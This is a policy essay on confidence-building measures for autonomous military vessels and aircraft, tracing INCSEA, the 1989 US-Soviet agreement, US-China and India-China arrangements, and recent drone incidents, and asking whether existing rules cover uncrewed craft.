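# Rules of the Road and Codes of Conduct for Autonomous Military Systems as Confidence-Building Measures Between States

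## What happens when rival states' autonomous systems meet?

Rules of the road for autonomous military systems are proposed agreements between states on how uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines should move, signal, and use or withhold force when they meet a rival's forces. Diplomats class these rules as confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are steps that states take, alone or together, to lower the risk of a war that neither wants. States may also endorse them as a code of conduct, a written set of rules or principles that is usually not legally binding. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships and military aircraft would behave around each other. Interest in a successor has grown because armed forces now send uncrewed craft into the same contested waters and airspace, and because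 software steers a growing share of them.

### The Black Sea collision

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven surveillance drone flown remotely by a crew on the ground, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the drone was in international airspace, the fighters several times dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it, and one struck its propeller at about 7:03 a.m. Central European Time, so that US forces had to bring it down in the sea. Two days later, U.S. European Command published an edited 42-second video with *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023). In the video, a Su-27 releases fuel as it passes over the drone, whose propeller is still intact. The fighter then makes a closer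 pass, and the camera feed was lost for about a minute at the collision. When the picture returns, the propeller is damaged.

The Russian defence ministry gave a different account in a statement carried by The Week (2023). It said that the drone had flown with its transponders (the devices that broadcast an aircraft's identity and position) turned off and had entered airspace that Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine. According to the ministry, Russian fighters went up to identify the drone, which lost height after "quick manoeuvring" and hit the water, and no Russian aircraft had touched it or fired on it. The two defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Sergei Shoigu, spoke by phone the next day for the first time in five months. According to RFE/RL's *Washington Says Drone Intercept Was Intentional*, Shoigu blamed the United States for ignoring the flight restrictions, and his ministry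 warned that Russia would answer provocations in kind. Austin declined to call the incident an act of war.

General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told reporters that the intercept and the aggressive flying were deliberate, but he said "we don't know yet" whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone (Stars and Stripes, 2023). A human pilot was flying the fighter, and a human crew was controlling the drone.

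Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Thomas Shugart warns against expecting too much of agreed rules. He judges in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that CBMs would probably not have prevented the collision, since nothing stops a state from breaking an agreement if it wants to. That seems right about the harassment but less certain about the collision itself, because perhaps nobody wanted it and rules of the road are meant to prevent unwanted collisions.

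### Terms

An uncrewed system is a vessel, aircraft or vehicle with nobody aboard. A remotely piloted system, like the Reaper, has a person steering it over a link. In an autonomous system, software chooses the actions for some period without an operator's input. One craft can switch from remotely piloted to autonomous during a single mission, for example if the software takes over when jamming cuts the link. An autonomous system doesn't need to carry a weapon, and an unarmed survey vessel that steers itself can still collide with a frigate. Such a vessel falls outside the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls this definition functional because it depends on the human's role rather than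 the hardware.

Writers on military crises distinguish two kinds of escalation that nobody wants. Escalation is accidental when it starts from an accident or another unplanned incident, and inadvertent when a deliberate act provokes a reaction that the side responsible did not foresee. If Washington had retaliated over the Black Sea for a blow the Russian pilot did not intend, the escalation would have been accidental. If Moscow had considered dumping fuel ordinary harassment and Washington had treated it as an attack, the escalation would have been inadvertent. Training, discipline and safe distances reduce accidents, while inadvertent escalation becomes less likely when each side knows what the other will treat as an attack. Sacks (2023) argues in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that autonomous weapons raise the risk of both kinds. They also blur the distinction,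 because a machine can work exactly as its programmers intended and still do something its commander would have forbidden.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting CBMs into four kinds:

- exchanging information, as Washington and Moscow did over the hotline they agreed on in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis;
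- inspection, in which states admit each other's inspectors or observers;
- rules of the road for military operations, such as INCSEA;
- restraints on the readiness or movement of forces, such as the limits that India and China accepted on military build-ups along their disputed border.

Arms control requires states to give up a weapon or some use of it, but a state can sign any of these CBMs and keep its entire arsenal. Such measures were possible in the Cold War because the superpowers shared a narrow interest. Both accepted that war might come, but wanted any war to result from a decision rather than a misunderstanding. The proposals for autonomous systems draw mostly on rules of the road and add some exchange of information.

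### Why software changes an encounter

A naval officer patrolling near disputed islands may have guidance from the capital that amounts to, in Horowitz and Scharre's words, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." These aims conflict, and the officer decides on the spot how to balance them, based on how the other captain is behaving, the state of relations that week, and what the admiral would probably say. Officers can also set guidance aside when it plainly no longer fits the situation.

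Horowitz and Scharre wrote in January 2021 that the most advanced AI systems had no ability to understand such broad guidance. Language models can now handle such a sentence without trouble. In October 2026, the US Air Force said an F-22 pilot had given high-level tactical directives to an uncrewed jet, whose software carried them out in flight, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. But parsing an order is easier than judging, during a standoff, whether a rival's sharp turn is a provocation or bad seamanship. Most systems in the field also run much narrower software, and CSIS found in mid-2026 that nobody had yet fielded a drone that takes a goal and works out everything else for itself. A weaker objection therefore remains, that a commander has very little evidence of how a machine would balance the two halves of the order in an unfamiliar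 situation.

A commander who cannot leave such judgements to the machine has to specify beforehand what it will do. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat must block any foreign government vessel that comes within 500 metres of a reef, and a foreign coastguard cutter loses its engine and drifts over the line. A lieutenant would see the trouble and let the cutter drift, but the boat blocks it, as instructed. In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe this as leaders tying their own hands with actions specified in advance, for situations that no commander can fully foresee. Even without firing, an autonomous system can appear to escalate by crossing into another state's territory. If the boat is running without a radio link, its owners cannot call it back, even after the politics have changed. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after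 a peace treaty had been signed because word had not reached them.

Fixed rules have the advantage of being predictable. Sacks imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels whose software attacks any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. If the vessels reliably do this and the approaching fleet knows it, he calls the result a tripwire and rates it the most stable of his cases. If the vessels are reliable but the fleet has not been warned, it has to guess. If the fleet has been warned but the vessels are unreliable, the warning is a bluff. If the vessels are unreliable and the fleet has not been warned, neither side knows what will happen when the fleet comes within the set distance. On this reasoning, a rigid machine is dangerous mainly when its rules are secret or it is unreliable.

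Secrecy is the norm, though. Other navies can see a ship's guns and heading, and they have long experience of how captains behave, but they cannot see its code. Shugart points out in the 2024 CNAS report that autonomy is mostly a matter of software, so an autonomous weapon looks essentially the same as a remotely piloted one. A pilot flying alongside an uncrewed aircraft may be unable to tell whether a person is controlling it. The aircraft's past behavior may also be a poor guide to what it will do today. The YFQ-44A, an American prototype, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight, according to Hindustan Times, and its owners can load new tactics as an update without changing anything on the outside. Where the software is a neural network, Sacks notes, even its engineers struggle to trace why it acted as it did.

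Rules that are harmless alone can also cause problems when two such systems meet. Suppose two rival navies each program a patrol boat to escort foreign vessels through a disputed strait, staying ahead by always going two knots faster. Either boat would escort a 12-knot freighter at a steady 14 knots. When the boats meet each other, one goes to 14 knots, the other to 16, the first to 18, and so on until both are running side by side at top speed. Each rule would pass any trial against ordinary traffic, but neither navy could have tested the two together because neither had the other's code.

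Horowitz and Scharre take their real example from financial markets, where trading algorithms have interacted in ways that nobody expected. They add that this can happen even with quite simple programs. The parallel is imperfect because markets move in fractions of a second, whereas people would have some time to step in between two boats in a strait, though less between two aircraft. In a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. They concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at reading an opponent's signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. One exploratory game shows that experienced people find such a spiral plausible, but it cannot show how often one would occur. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that some writers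 go further and warn of "flash wars", in which fighting grows at machine speed.

If an autonomous vessel fires on a frigate, the frigate's government has to work out why. The vessel's government may have meant to send a message, or the software may have failed or followed a rule that nobody thought through. Horowitz and Scharre concede that this is an old problem, since governments have never been sure that a rival's local commander was acting on orders, and Milley's answer about the Su-27 supports their point. With a pilot, the doubt is over what one person intended, but an autonomous system may have acted without any human intending it, and the government that owns the system may need days to find out. A government that did order the attack may also be tempted to blame the software, because its rival has no quick way to disprove the claim.

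### How far autonomy had come by late 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing three civilians. According to Hindustan Times's summary of a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, the drone had flown with about five others, none of them in radio contact with anyone, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that human operators had chosen the petrol station.

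Ukrainian specialists based their finding on the wreckage. The drones had no antennas for remote control and carried a type of Nvidia minicomputer sold to students and hobbyists. Its data was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code listing what it should attack. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

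Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Kyiv had tested its own fully autonomous system against targets in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Both sides far more commonly use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy: an operator picks the target, and the software keeps tracking it for the final seconds after jamming has cut the link. Sources use these terms loosely. For example, the CSIS paper that found no true end-to-end autonomy in the field also describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

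The larger air forces are moving in the same direction with more expensive aircraft. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two designs of uncrewed jet into production, and it calls the first design semi-autonomous. It aims to have more than 150 of the jets flying alongside crewed fighters by the end of the decade. In January, Chinese state television showed what it said was a single soldier controlling a swarm of over 200 drones, but Hindustan Times says nobody has independently verified the claim.

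Zaporizhzhia, however, is a case of targeting in a war already under way. The questions it raises about civilians and about who is responsible for a machine's choice belong to the law of war, and governments have argued over them in Geneva for 12 years. Rules of the road are mainly for states that are at peace, however uneasily, and want to stay that way. Investigators could establish what the software had done in the strike because they had the wreckage and could read the computer, but in peacetime nobody can do this with a vessel that sails past.

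In peacetime, such encounters are most likely where rival forces already meet. Horowitz and Scharre list escalatory incidents involving drones in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. In the CNAS report, Shugart thinks the danger of accidental war is higher than usual between the United States and China, though he grants that few major wars have begun by accident. This is because an incident would probably happen in waters that Beijing regards as its own and Washington as international, so each would blame the other from the start. The two militaries also make little use of the communication links that helped to defuse Cold War crises. In missile warfare at sea, the side that strikes first has a large advantage, which gives both a reason to act before they have established the facts.

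It is less clear whether the absence of crews makes matters better or worse. The United States lost no airmen when it lost a drone over the Black Sea, which must have made restraint easier. Yet Sacks argues that leaders face less political resistance to aggressive operations when they risk fewer of their own people. Both effects are probably real, and together they could well produce more incidents that are each easier to contain.

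### Where the proposal came from

The idea of meeting these risks with CBMs dates from 2020. An early advocate was Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, who published an article that February calling for CBMs between the United States and China, including on military AI, with INCSEA as his example. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) made the academic case that September in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that states cannot be certain how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until they have fought with it, but could learn some of this sooner through talks. They also warned that Cold War measures would be unlikely to succeed unless adapted to present conditions.

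Four months later, Horowitz and Scharre made the idea more specific in the CNAS paper. They described an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a counterpart to INCSEA for autonomous military systems, especially in the air and at sea. Like their other suggestions, they presented it as a preliminary concept for research and discussion, not as a recommendation. They thought it might work because warships far from home had always operated with considerable autonomy, and rival states had previously agreed on how those ships should behave.

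## How did earlier agreements on military encounters work?

INCSEA followed nearly a decade in which American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists low passes by aircraft, mock attacks on ships, and "shouldering", in which one ship deliberately bumps another. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American carrier Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed into the water on its next attempt, killing its crew. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them away from a carrier's flight operations. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, drawing on the historian David Winkler, traces the incidents to the growth of the Soviet fleet after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

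The United States proposed talks on incidents at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies negotiated the agreement themselves. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that they needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev.

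### What INCSEA required

INCSEA let both navies go on shadowing each other. Their captains first had to observe the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which cover such matters as who gives way and what lights a ship shows. Merchant captains live by the same regulations, but they do not trail each other for days or practise bombing runs, so the two navies added rules of their own:

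- Ships operating close together stay well clear of each other, and do not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations.
- A ship that is watching another keeps far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. She must not "embarrass" the other ship, a seaman's word for getting in her way.
- Ships do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
- Ships in sight of each other announce what they are doing with signals from the COLREGs, the International Code of Signals or a list that the two navies agree on. They also signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines.
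- Aircraft commanders use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching the other side's aircraft and ships. They do not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

The ban on mock attacks addresses perhaps the most dangerous of these habits. A captain who sees missile launchers swing towards his ship cannot tell a drill from the start of a war, and he has very little time to decide which it is. If both navies follow the ban, he will rarely face that decision. The drawback is that a mock attack that breaks the ban is more alarming than it would have been when such attacks were common.

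The two sides set up a committee to consider adding fixed distances to the rules but never adopted any, so a captain still has to judge what "well clear" means for his ship in that day's sea. Officers could apply so loose a rule because they had learned much the same seamanship. A fixed limit of, say, 500 metres might also have tempted captains to stay just outside it.

Each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any planned activity on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. The first of these meetings led to a protocol in May 1973, in which both sides promised not to simulate attacks on each other's civilian ships either.

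### Why the navies kept it going

Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), judged that serious incidents had become rarer under the agreement. He gave much of the credit to naval officers who dealt with each other directly and without publicity. An attaché can deliver a complaint about a reckless captain, and an admiral can restrain the captain, without either government admitting anything in public. A foreign ministry would have to weigh the same complaint against its other aims with that country.

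The Soviet Navy also had its own stake in INCSEA. The Soviet Union had traditionally been a land power, and Pedrozo points out that the agreement gave its navy a relationship with its American counterpart, which the Red Army did not have. He adds that both countries wanted free access to the world's oceans, so they had little reason to dispute whether the other's ships could be on the high seas.

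### Was it the agreement or détente?

Few counts of incidents are public. Pedrozo writes that the number fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement's entry into force, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. He doesn't break the figures down by severity, so the drop could be in near-collisions or in minor discourtesies.

The dates are a bigger problem because by 1974 Washington and Moscow were in the middle of détente, the easing of relations that also produced the first limits on their nuclear missiles. Friendlier governments might have restrained their captains without any agreement, so either explanation could account for a fall in those two years. The period after December 1979 is a better test, because détente collapsed when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. If good relations alone had restrained the captains, the harassment should have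 come back.

In the spring of 1980 the United States sent the landing ship Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the US Navy claimed six violations of the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement between 11 and 18 April, and that two more incidents followed that month. American officials considered postponing the agreement's annual review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that postponing it would let the Soviets claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow in May but declined the usual excursions, which annoyed its Soviet hosts, who repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

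The reviews continued, though with less ceremony. Soviet visitors toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia. John Lehman, President Reagan's Secretary of the Navy, told reporters in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained.

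That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island, and Soviet ships then tried to interfere with American and Japanese vessels working on the recovery. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the INCSEA channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, said the Americans told the Soviets to cut it out, "and they did". Two years later Lehman said the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

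By Lehman's account, incidents stayed well below their old level for years after détente ended, so détente probably does not explain the whole fall. Other explanations are harder to rule out. The Soviet fleet was new to distant waters in the 1960s, and its captains may have become better seamen. The revised COLREGs, which took effect in 1977, may also have helped. Nearly all of the testimony comes from American officers and officials, who had reason to think well of their own arrangement.

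The most persuasive evidence that the agreement worked comes from episodes in which one navy complained about a practice and the other stopped it. Soviet captains did not always obey the agreement, and new kinds of harassment kept appearing. But both navies had a procedure for dealing with these problems, and they kept it in place while their governments were barely talking.

### The Black Sea bumping

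INCSEA applies "on and over the high seas", not in territorial waters. In March 1986 the US cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea, exercising the right of innocent passage, under which a ship may cross another state's coastal waters if it does not threaten that state. The Soviet government did not accept that foreign warships had that right there. A Soviet frigate and two border guard vessels confronted the American ships, which left after about two hours, and the diplomatic dispute lasted for weeks.

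The same two American ships returned on 12 February 1988. This time the Soviet frigate Bezzavetny bumped Yorktown to push her towards international waters, while a smaller frigate, SKR-6, shouldered Caron. Yorktown reported minor hull damage. The Soviet captains hit the American ships on purpose, in a dispute over whether those ships had any right to be there, which INCSEA did not address.

Pedrozo treats the collision as an exception to a generally good record. It could equally show the limit of such agreements, since rules on how to behave in a place help little when two states disagree about who may enter it. In 1989 the two governments issued a joint statement that all ships, including warships, had the right of innocent passage without asking permission, and the bumping ended.

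Other Western navies copied the model, including its restriction to waters beyond the territorial sea. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Britain signed in July 1986, four months after the first confrontation off Crimea, and its agreement includes the restriction in its title, *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1987).

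### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

In June 1989 the chiefs of the American and Soviet armed forces signed a broader agreement, which covered land and air forces as well as ships. The official text, the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), lists four activities that the two sides must take measures to prevent when their forces are close together in peacetime:

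- entering the other's territory by accident or in an emergency;
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
- hampering the other's forces, in a way that could cause harm, inside a "Special Caution Area", a region that both sides have agreed to treat as sensitive;
- interfering with the other's command and control networks in a way that could cause harm.

Much of the rest is practical detail. The annexes give radio frequencies for each kind of encounter (121.5 or 243.0 megahertz between aircraft, for example) and a table of phrases and signals for crews who cannot understand each other. If a helicopter crew strays over the border in fog, they must keep trying to reach the other side by radio, and the other side must answer with instructions and whatever help it can give. If the crew land where they are told to, they may contact their attaché, and the other side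 must protect the helicopter.

The provision on interference works in a similar way. Forces that suspect the other side of disrupting their networks may notify it, and if it finds that it is responsible, it must stop quickly. This relies on honesty, because a state that is jamming on purpose can deny it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, American and Soviet officials said that the pact concerned only unintentional acts and was not meant to prevent another KAL 007.

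The 1989 agreement applies to the US Coast Guard and the Soviet border troops, whereas INCSEA is an agreement between navies. A Joint Military Commission was to meet at least once a year to consider compliance, modeled on the INCSEA reviews. INCSEA was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Russia was therefore presumably still required to treat American aircraft with "caution and prudence" when its fighters dumped fuel on the Reaper in 2023, although whether such duties extend to uncrewed aircraft is a separate question.

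### The United States and China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because they recalled the Cold War, according to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement borrowed many of INCSEA's provisions, including confidential annual consultations, but left out the special signals that the American and Soviet navies had devised in INCSEA's first year.

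On 1 April 2001 a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot ejected but did not survive. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on Hainan, and China held its crew for eleven days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. Each government blamed the other's pilot. American and Chinese officials did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September, at a special meeting on Guam, and they met again in Beijing in December.

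The meetings could not settle whether the EP-3 should have been there. It was flying off the Chinese coast in China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea, up to 200 nautical miles wide, in which a coastal state controls the fish and minerals. The United States holds that foreign forces may carry out surveys and reconnaissance in such zones. China replied after the collision that these activities threatened its security. A week before the collision, a Chinese frigate had ordered an American survey ship, the Bowditch, out of the zone. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels interfered with the Impeccable, an unarmed US surveillance ship. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable of its towed equipment and then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop.

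Pedrozo, who had worked in the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, used this record to argue in 2012 against a full INCSEA with China. Some of his reasons are weaker now. He thought such an agreement would flatter China's navy, which then had no aircraft carriers, by treating it as an equal, but China now has three. He also quoted Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, who said the COLREGs were already enough. But the COLREGs do not ban mock attacks, a rule that merchant shipping does not need.

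Two of his objections are stronger. First, he thinks the American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled, whereas Washington and Moscow agreed about the high seas and eventually about innocent passage. Second, most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese fisheries and oceanographic agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement does not cover. The 1989 US-Soviet text suggests a partial answer to the second objection, since states can name their coast guards in an agreement. Fishing boats and cargo ships would be harder to include because their owners can claim to be acting on their own.

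Later agreements filled some of the gaps in the 1998 text. In April 2014, Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which now has 21 participating countries. CUES provides standard signals and radio phrases for ships that meet by chance. Under the code, commanders should avoid provocations such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at another vessel. China had opposed earlier drafts because they referred to the code's possible legal standing, but it accepted a version that was not legally binding. American and Chinese ships practised using CUES that December during an anti-piracy exercise.

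In November 2014 the two defence ministries also signed a memorandum on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. The first detailed rules covered ships, and a supplement in September 2015 added encounters between aircraft. These understandings are voluntary, and Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls them ambiguous. One of them does provide for an annual assessment of the previous year's incidents.

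Close encounters continued. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the US destroyer Decatur, which was sailing near reefs that China claims in the Spratly Islands. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These are one side's complaints, and the higher count may partly reflect more flights or closer record-keeping. CUES may well have helped in the many meetings between ships that passed without incident, which no list of incidents would include. Still, the aircraft rules had been in place for six years when the two-year count began, and it is hard to see any restraint in the numbers.

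### The border between India and China

India and China have never agreed where their Himalayan border runs. In agreements signed in 1993 and 1996, they promised to respect the Line of Actual Control, the boundary between the areas their armies hold, and to limit their forces near it. The 1996 agreement also bans both sides from opening fire or setting off explosions within two kilometres of the line. Agreements in 2005 and 2013 added procedures for patrols that meet each other.

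On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones, clubs and iron rods. India lost 20 men, and China announced eight months later that four of its soldiers had died. These were the first deaths in a clash on the border since 1975. India accused China of massing troops near the Line of Actual Control since early May, contrary to the 1993 agreement, while China said Indian soldiers had crossed the line first. On either account, the agreements failed to keep the two armies apart or to stop a face-off from becoming lethal.

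Yet nobody fired. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said the Indian soldiers were carrying weapons but followed a long-standing practice, under the agreements of 1996 and 2005, of not using firearms in face-offs. The rule may not be the only reason, because both countries have nuclear weapons and good reasons to avoid a war. But men in a brawl at night are more likely to act from habit than to think about nuclear strategy, and the armies had been practising this restraint for decades. The rule is also much simpler than an instruction to stay "well clear", because it requires no judgement of distance or intention, and everyone nearby can hear when somebody breaks it.

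The ban may also have made soldiers readier to start fights, because they did not expect them to end in shooting. Those who came with clubs had evidently adapted to it. After the deaths, the restraint weakened. Indian newspapers reported that the army had given local commanders permission to use firearms in exceptional circumstances. On 7 September each side accused the other of firing into the air near Pangong lake, the first shots on the border in 45 years.

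## Do existing rules cover vessels and aircraft without crews?

The diplomats who wrote most of the agreements on military encounters assumed that every ship and aircraft would have people aboard, so a frigate captain who meets an uncrewed patrol boat may not be sure which rules apply. Some agreements include this assumption in a definition, while others only imply it through the duties they impose, some of which require a person on the bridge.

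### What the definitions cover

INCSEA defines aircraft as "all military manned heavier-than-air and lighter-than-air craft", apart from spacecraft. The Reaper that went down in the Black Sea in 2023 had its crew on the ground, so it was not an aircraft under this definition. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) concludes that the Russian fighter's actions would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

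The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities defines "aircraft" more widely than INCSEA does, as "any military aircraft" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which includes a Reaper. But the four activities it restricts do not include dumping fuel on an aircraft in ordinary international airspace. INCSEA does prohibit that, but its prohibition does not cover a Reaper. So even if both agreements still applied in 2023, neither prohibited what the Russian pilots did.

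The legal definition of "warship" makes it difficult to apply existing rules to ships without crews. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears external marks of its nationality, has a commissioned officer in command and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), a restatement of the law of naval war, has the same crew requirement. INCSEA's definition is almost identical.

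An uncrewed patrol boat can easily belong to a navy and carry its markings, and an officer can command it from shore. The requirement for a crew is harder to meet. A navy could argue that the operators at their consoles are the crew, since they are under military discipline and steer the boat. That argument is reasonable for a remotely piloted boat but weak for one that chooses its own course for weeks while an officer occasionally checks on it.

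Under the convention, ships that a state owns or operates and uses only on non-commercial government service have the same immunity as warships from other states' jurisdiction on the high seas. Warship status matters mainly for what a vessel may do, such as stop a suspected pirate or, in wartime, attack the enemy. It also matters because agreements on encounters use the same definition of a warship, so a craft that does not meet it may lose their protection.

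INCSEA also applies to naval auxiliaries, the supply and support ships that fly an auxiliary flag, and its wording for them does not mention a crew. The agreement might therefore cover an uncrewed supply vessel but not an uncrewed missile boat, even though the missile boat is the one that other captains would worry about.

Shugart reads the 2014 US-China memorandum and CUES as excluding uncrewed warships too. According to the 2024 CNAS report, CUES does mention uncrewed aircraft but would probably need updating to cover fully autonomous ones. Shugart finds the 2015 supplement on air encounters ambiguous about how an uncrewed aircraft should avoid a collision, and it contains little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should behave towards each other.

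The COLREGs apply to "all vessels upon the high seas" and connected waters, according to the first rule as reproduced in Knowledge of Sea's *Rule of the Road (COLREG)*. They define a vessel as any water craft that is used, or could be used, for transport on water, without mentioning a crew. The definition covers an uncrewed patrol boat, though it's debatable whether it covers a small underwater vehicle that carries only its own instruments.

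Military aircraft have no equivalent rules. The 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* classes them as "state aircraft" and leaves them outside its rules. Governments promise only that their regulations for such aircraft will have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". A military drone must not endanger an airliner, but the convention has no rule on which of two military drones should turn away. It does address aircraft without pilots, which need special permission to fly over another state's territory.

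The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards under that convention, added basic rules for remotely piloted aircraft in 2012. In early 2024, CNAS described ICAO's work on the routine use of uncrewed aircraft as still at the draft stage. Fuller ICAO standards, on matters such as operating remotely piloted aircraft across borders, are due to apply from November 2026. These standards are for civil aircraft with a remote pilot in charge, so they do not cover military drones or aircraft that fly without a pilot's supervision.

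| Text | Uncrewed vessels | Uncrewed military aircraft | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA (1972) | Excludes them as warships; unclear for auxiliaries | Excludes them | Warships need a crew; aircraft must be "manned" |
| US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities (1989) | Unclear | Covers them | "Any military aircraft"; ships must be warships or auxiliaries |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Excludes them as warships on a literal reading; probably covers them as government ships | Not its subject | "Manned by a crew" |
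| CUES (2014) | Excludes them as warships | Mentions them; unclear for full autonomy | Its definition of a warship |
| US-China memorandum (2014) | Appears to exclude them as warships | Left to the 2015 supplement | Its definitions |
| Supplement to the memorandum (2015) | Not its subject | Unclear | Collision rules written with pilots in mind |
| COLREGs (1972) | Covers them; unclear for very small craft | Not its subject | "All vessels" |
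| Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944) | Not its subject | Excludes them, apart from "due regard" for civil aircraft | Military aircraft are "state aircraft" |

### China's seizure of a glider

On 15 December 2016, the crew of the Bowditch, the survey ship that a Chinese frigate had ordered away in 2001, were recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. These small, torpedo-shaped vehicles move by changing their buoyancy, and were collecting data such as water temperature and salinity. The crew of a Chinese naval ship lowered a boat and took one glider. The Bowditch's crew asked for it back by radio, but the Chinese ship left with it.

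The Pentagon called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States". China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. China returned the glider on 20 December.

The two governments chose their words for the glider carefully. If it was a vessel on government service, taking it breached its immunity, just as taking a crewed survey ship would have. If it was a device, the Chinese sailors had removed someone else's property from the sea, which is still objectionable but much less serious. The convention doesn't settle which it was, because it never defines "ship" or "vessel", and the glider certainly wasn't a warship.

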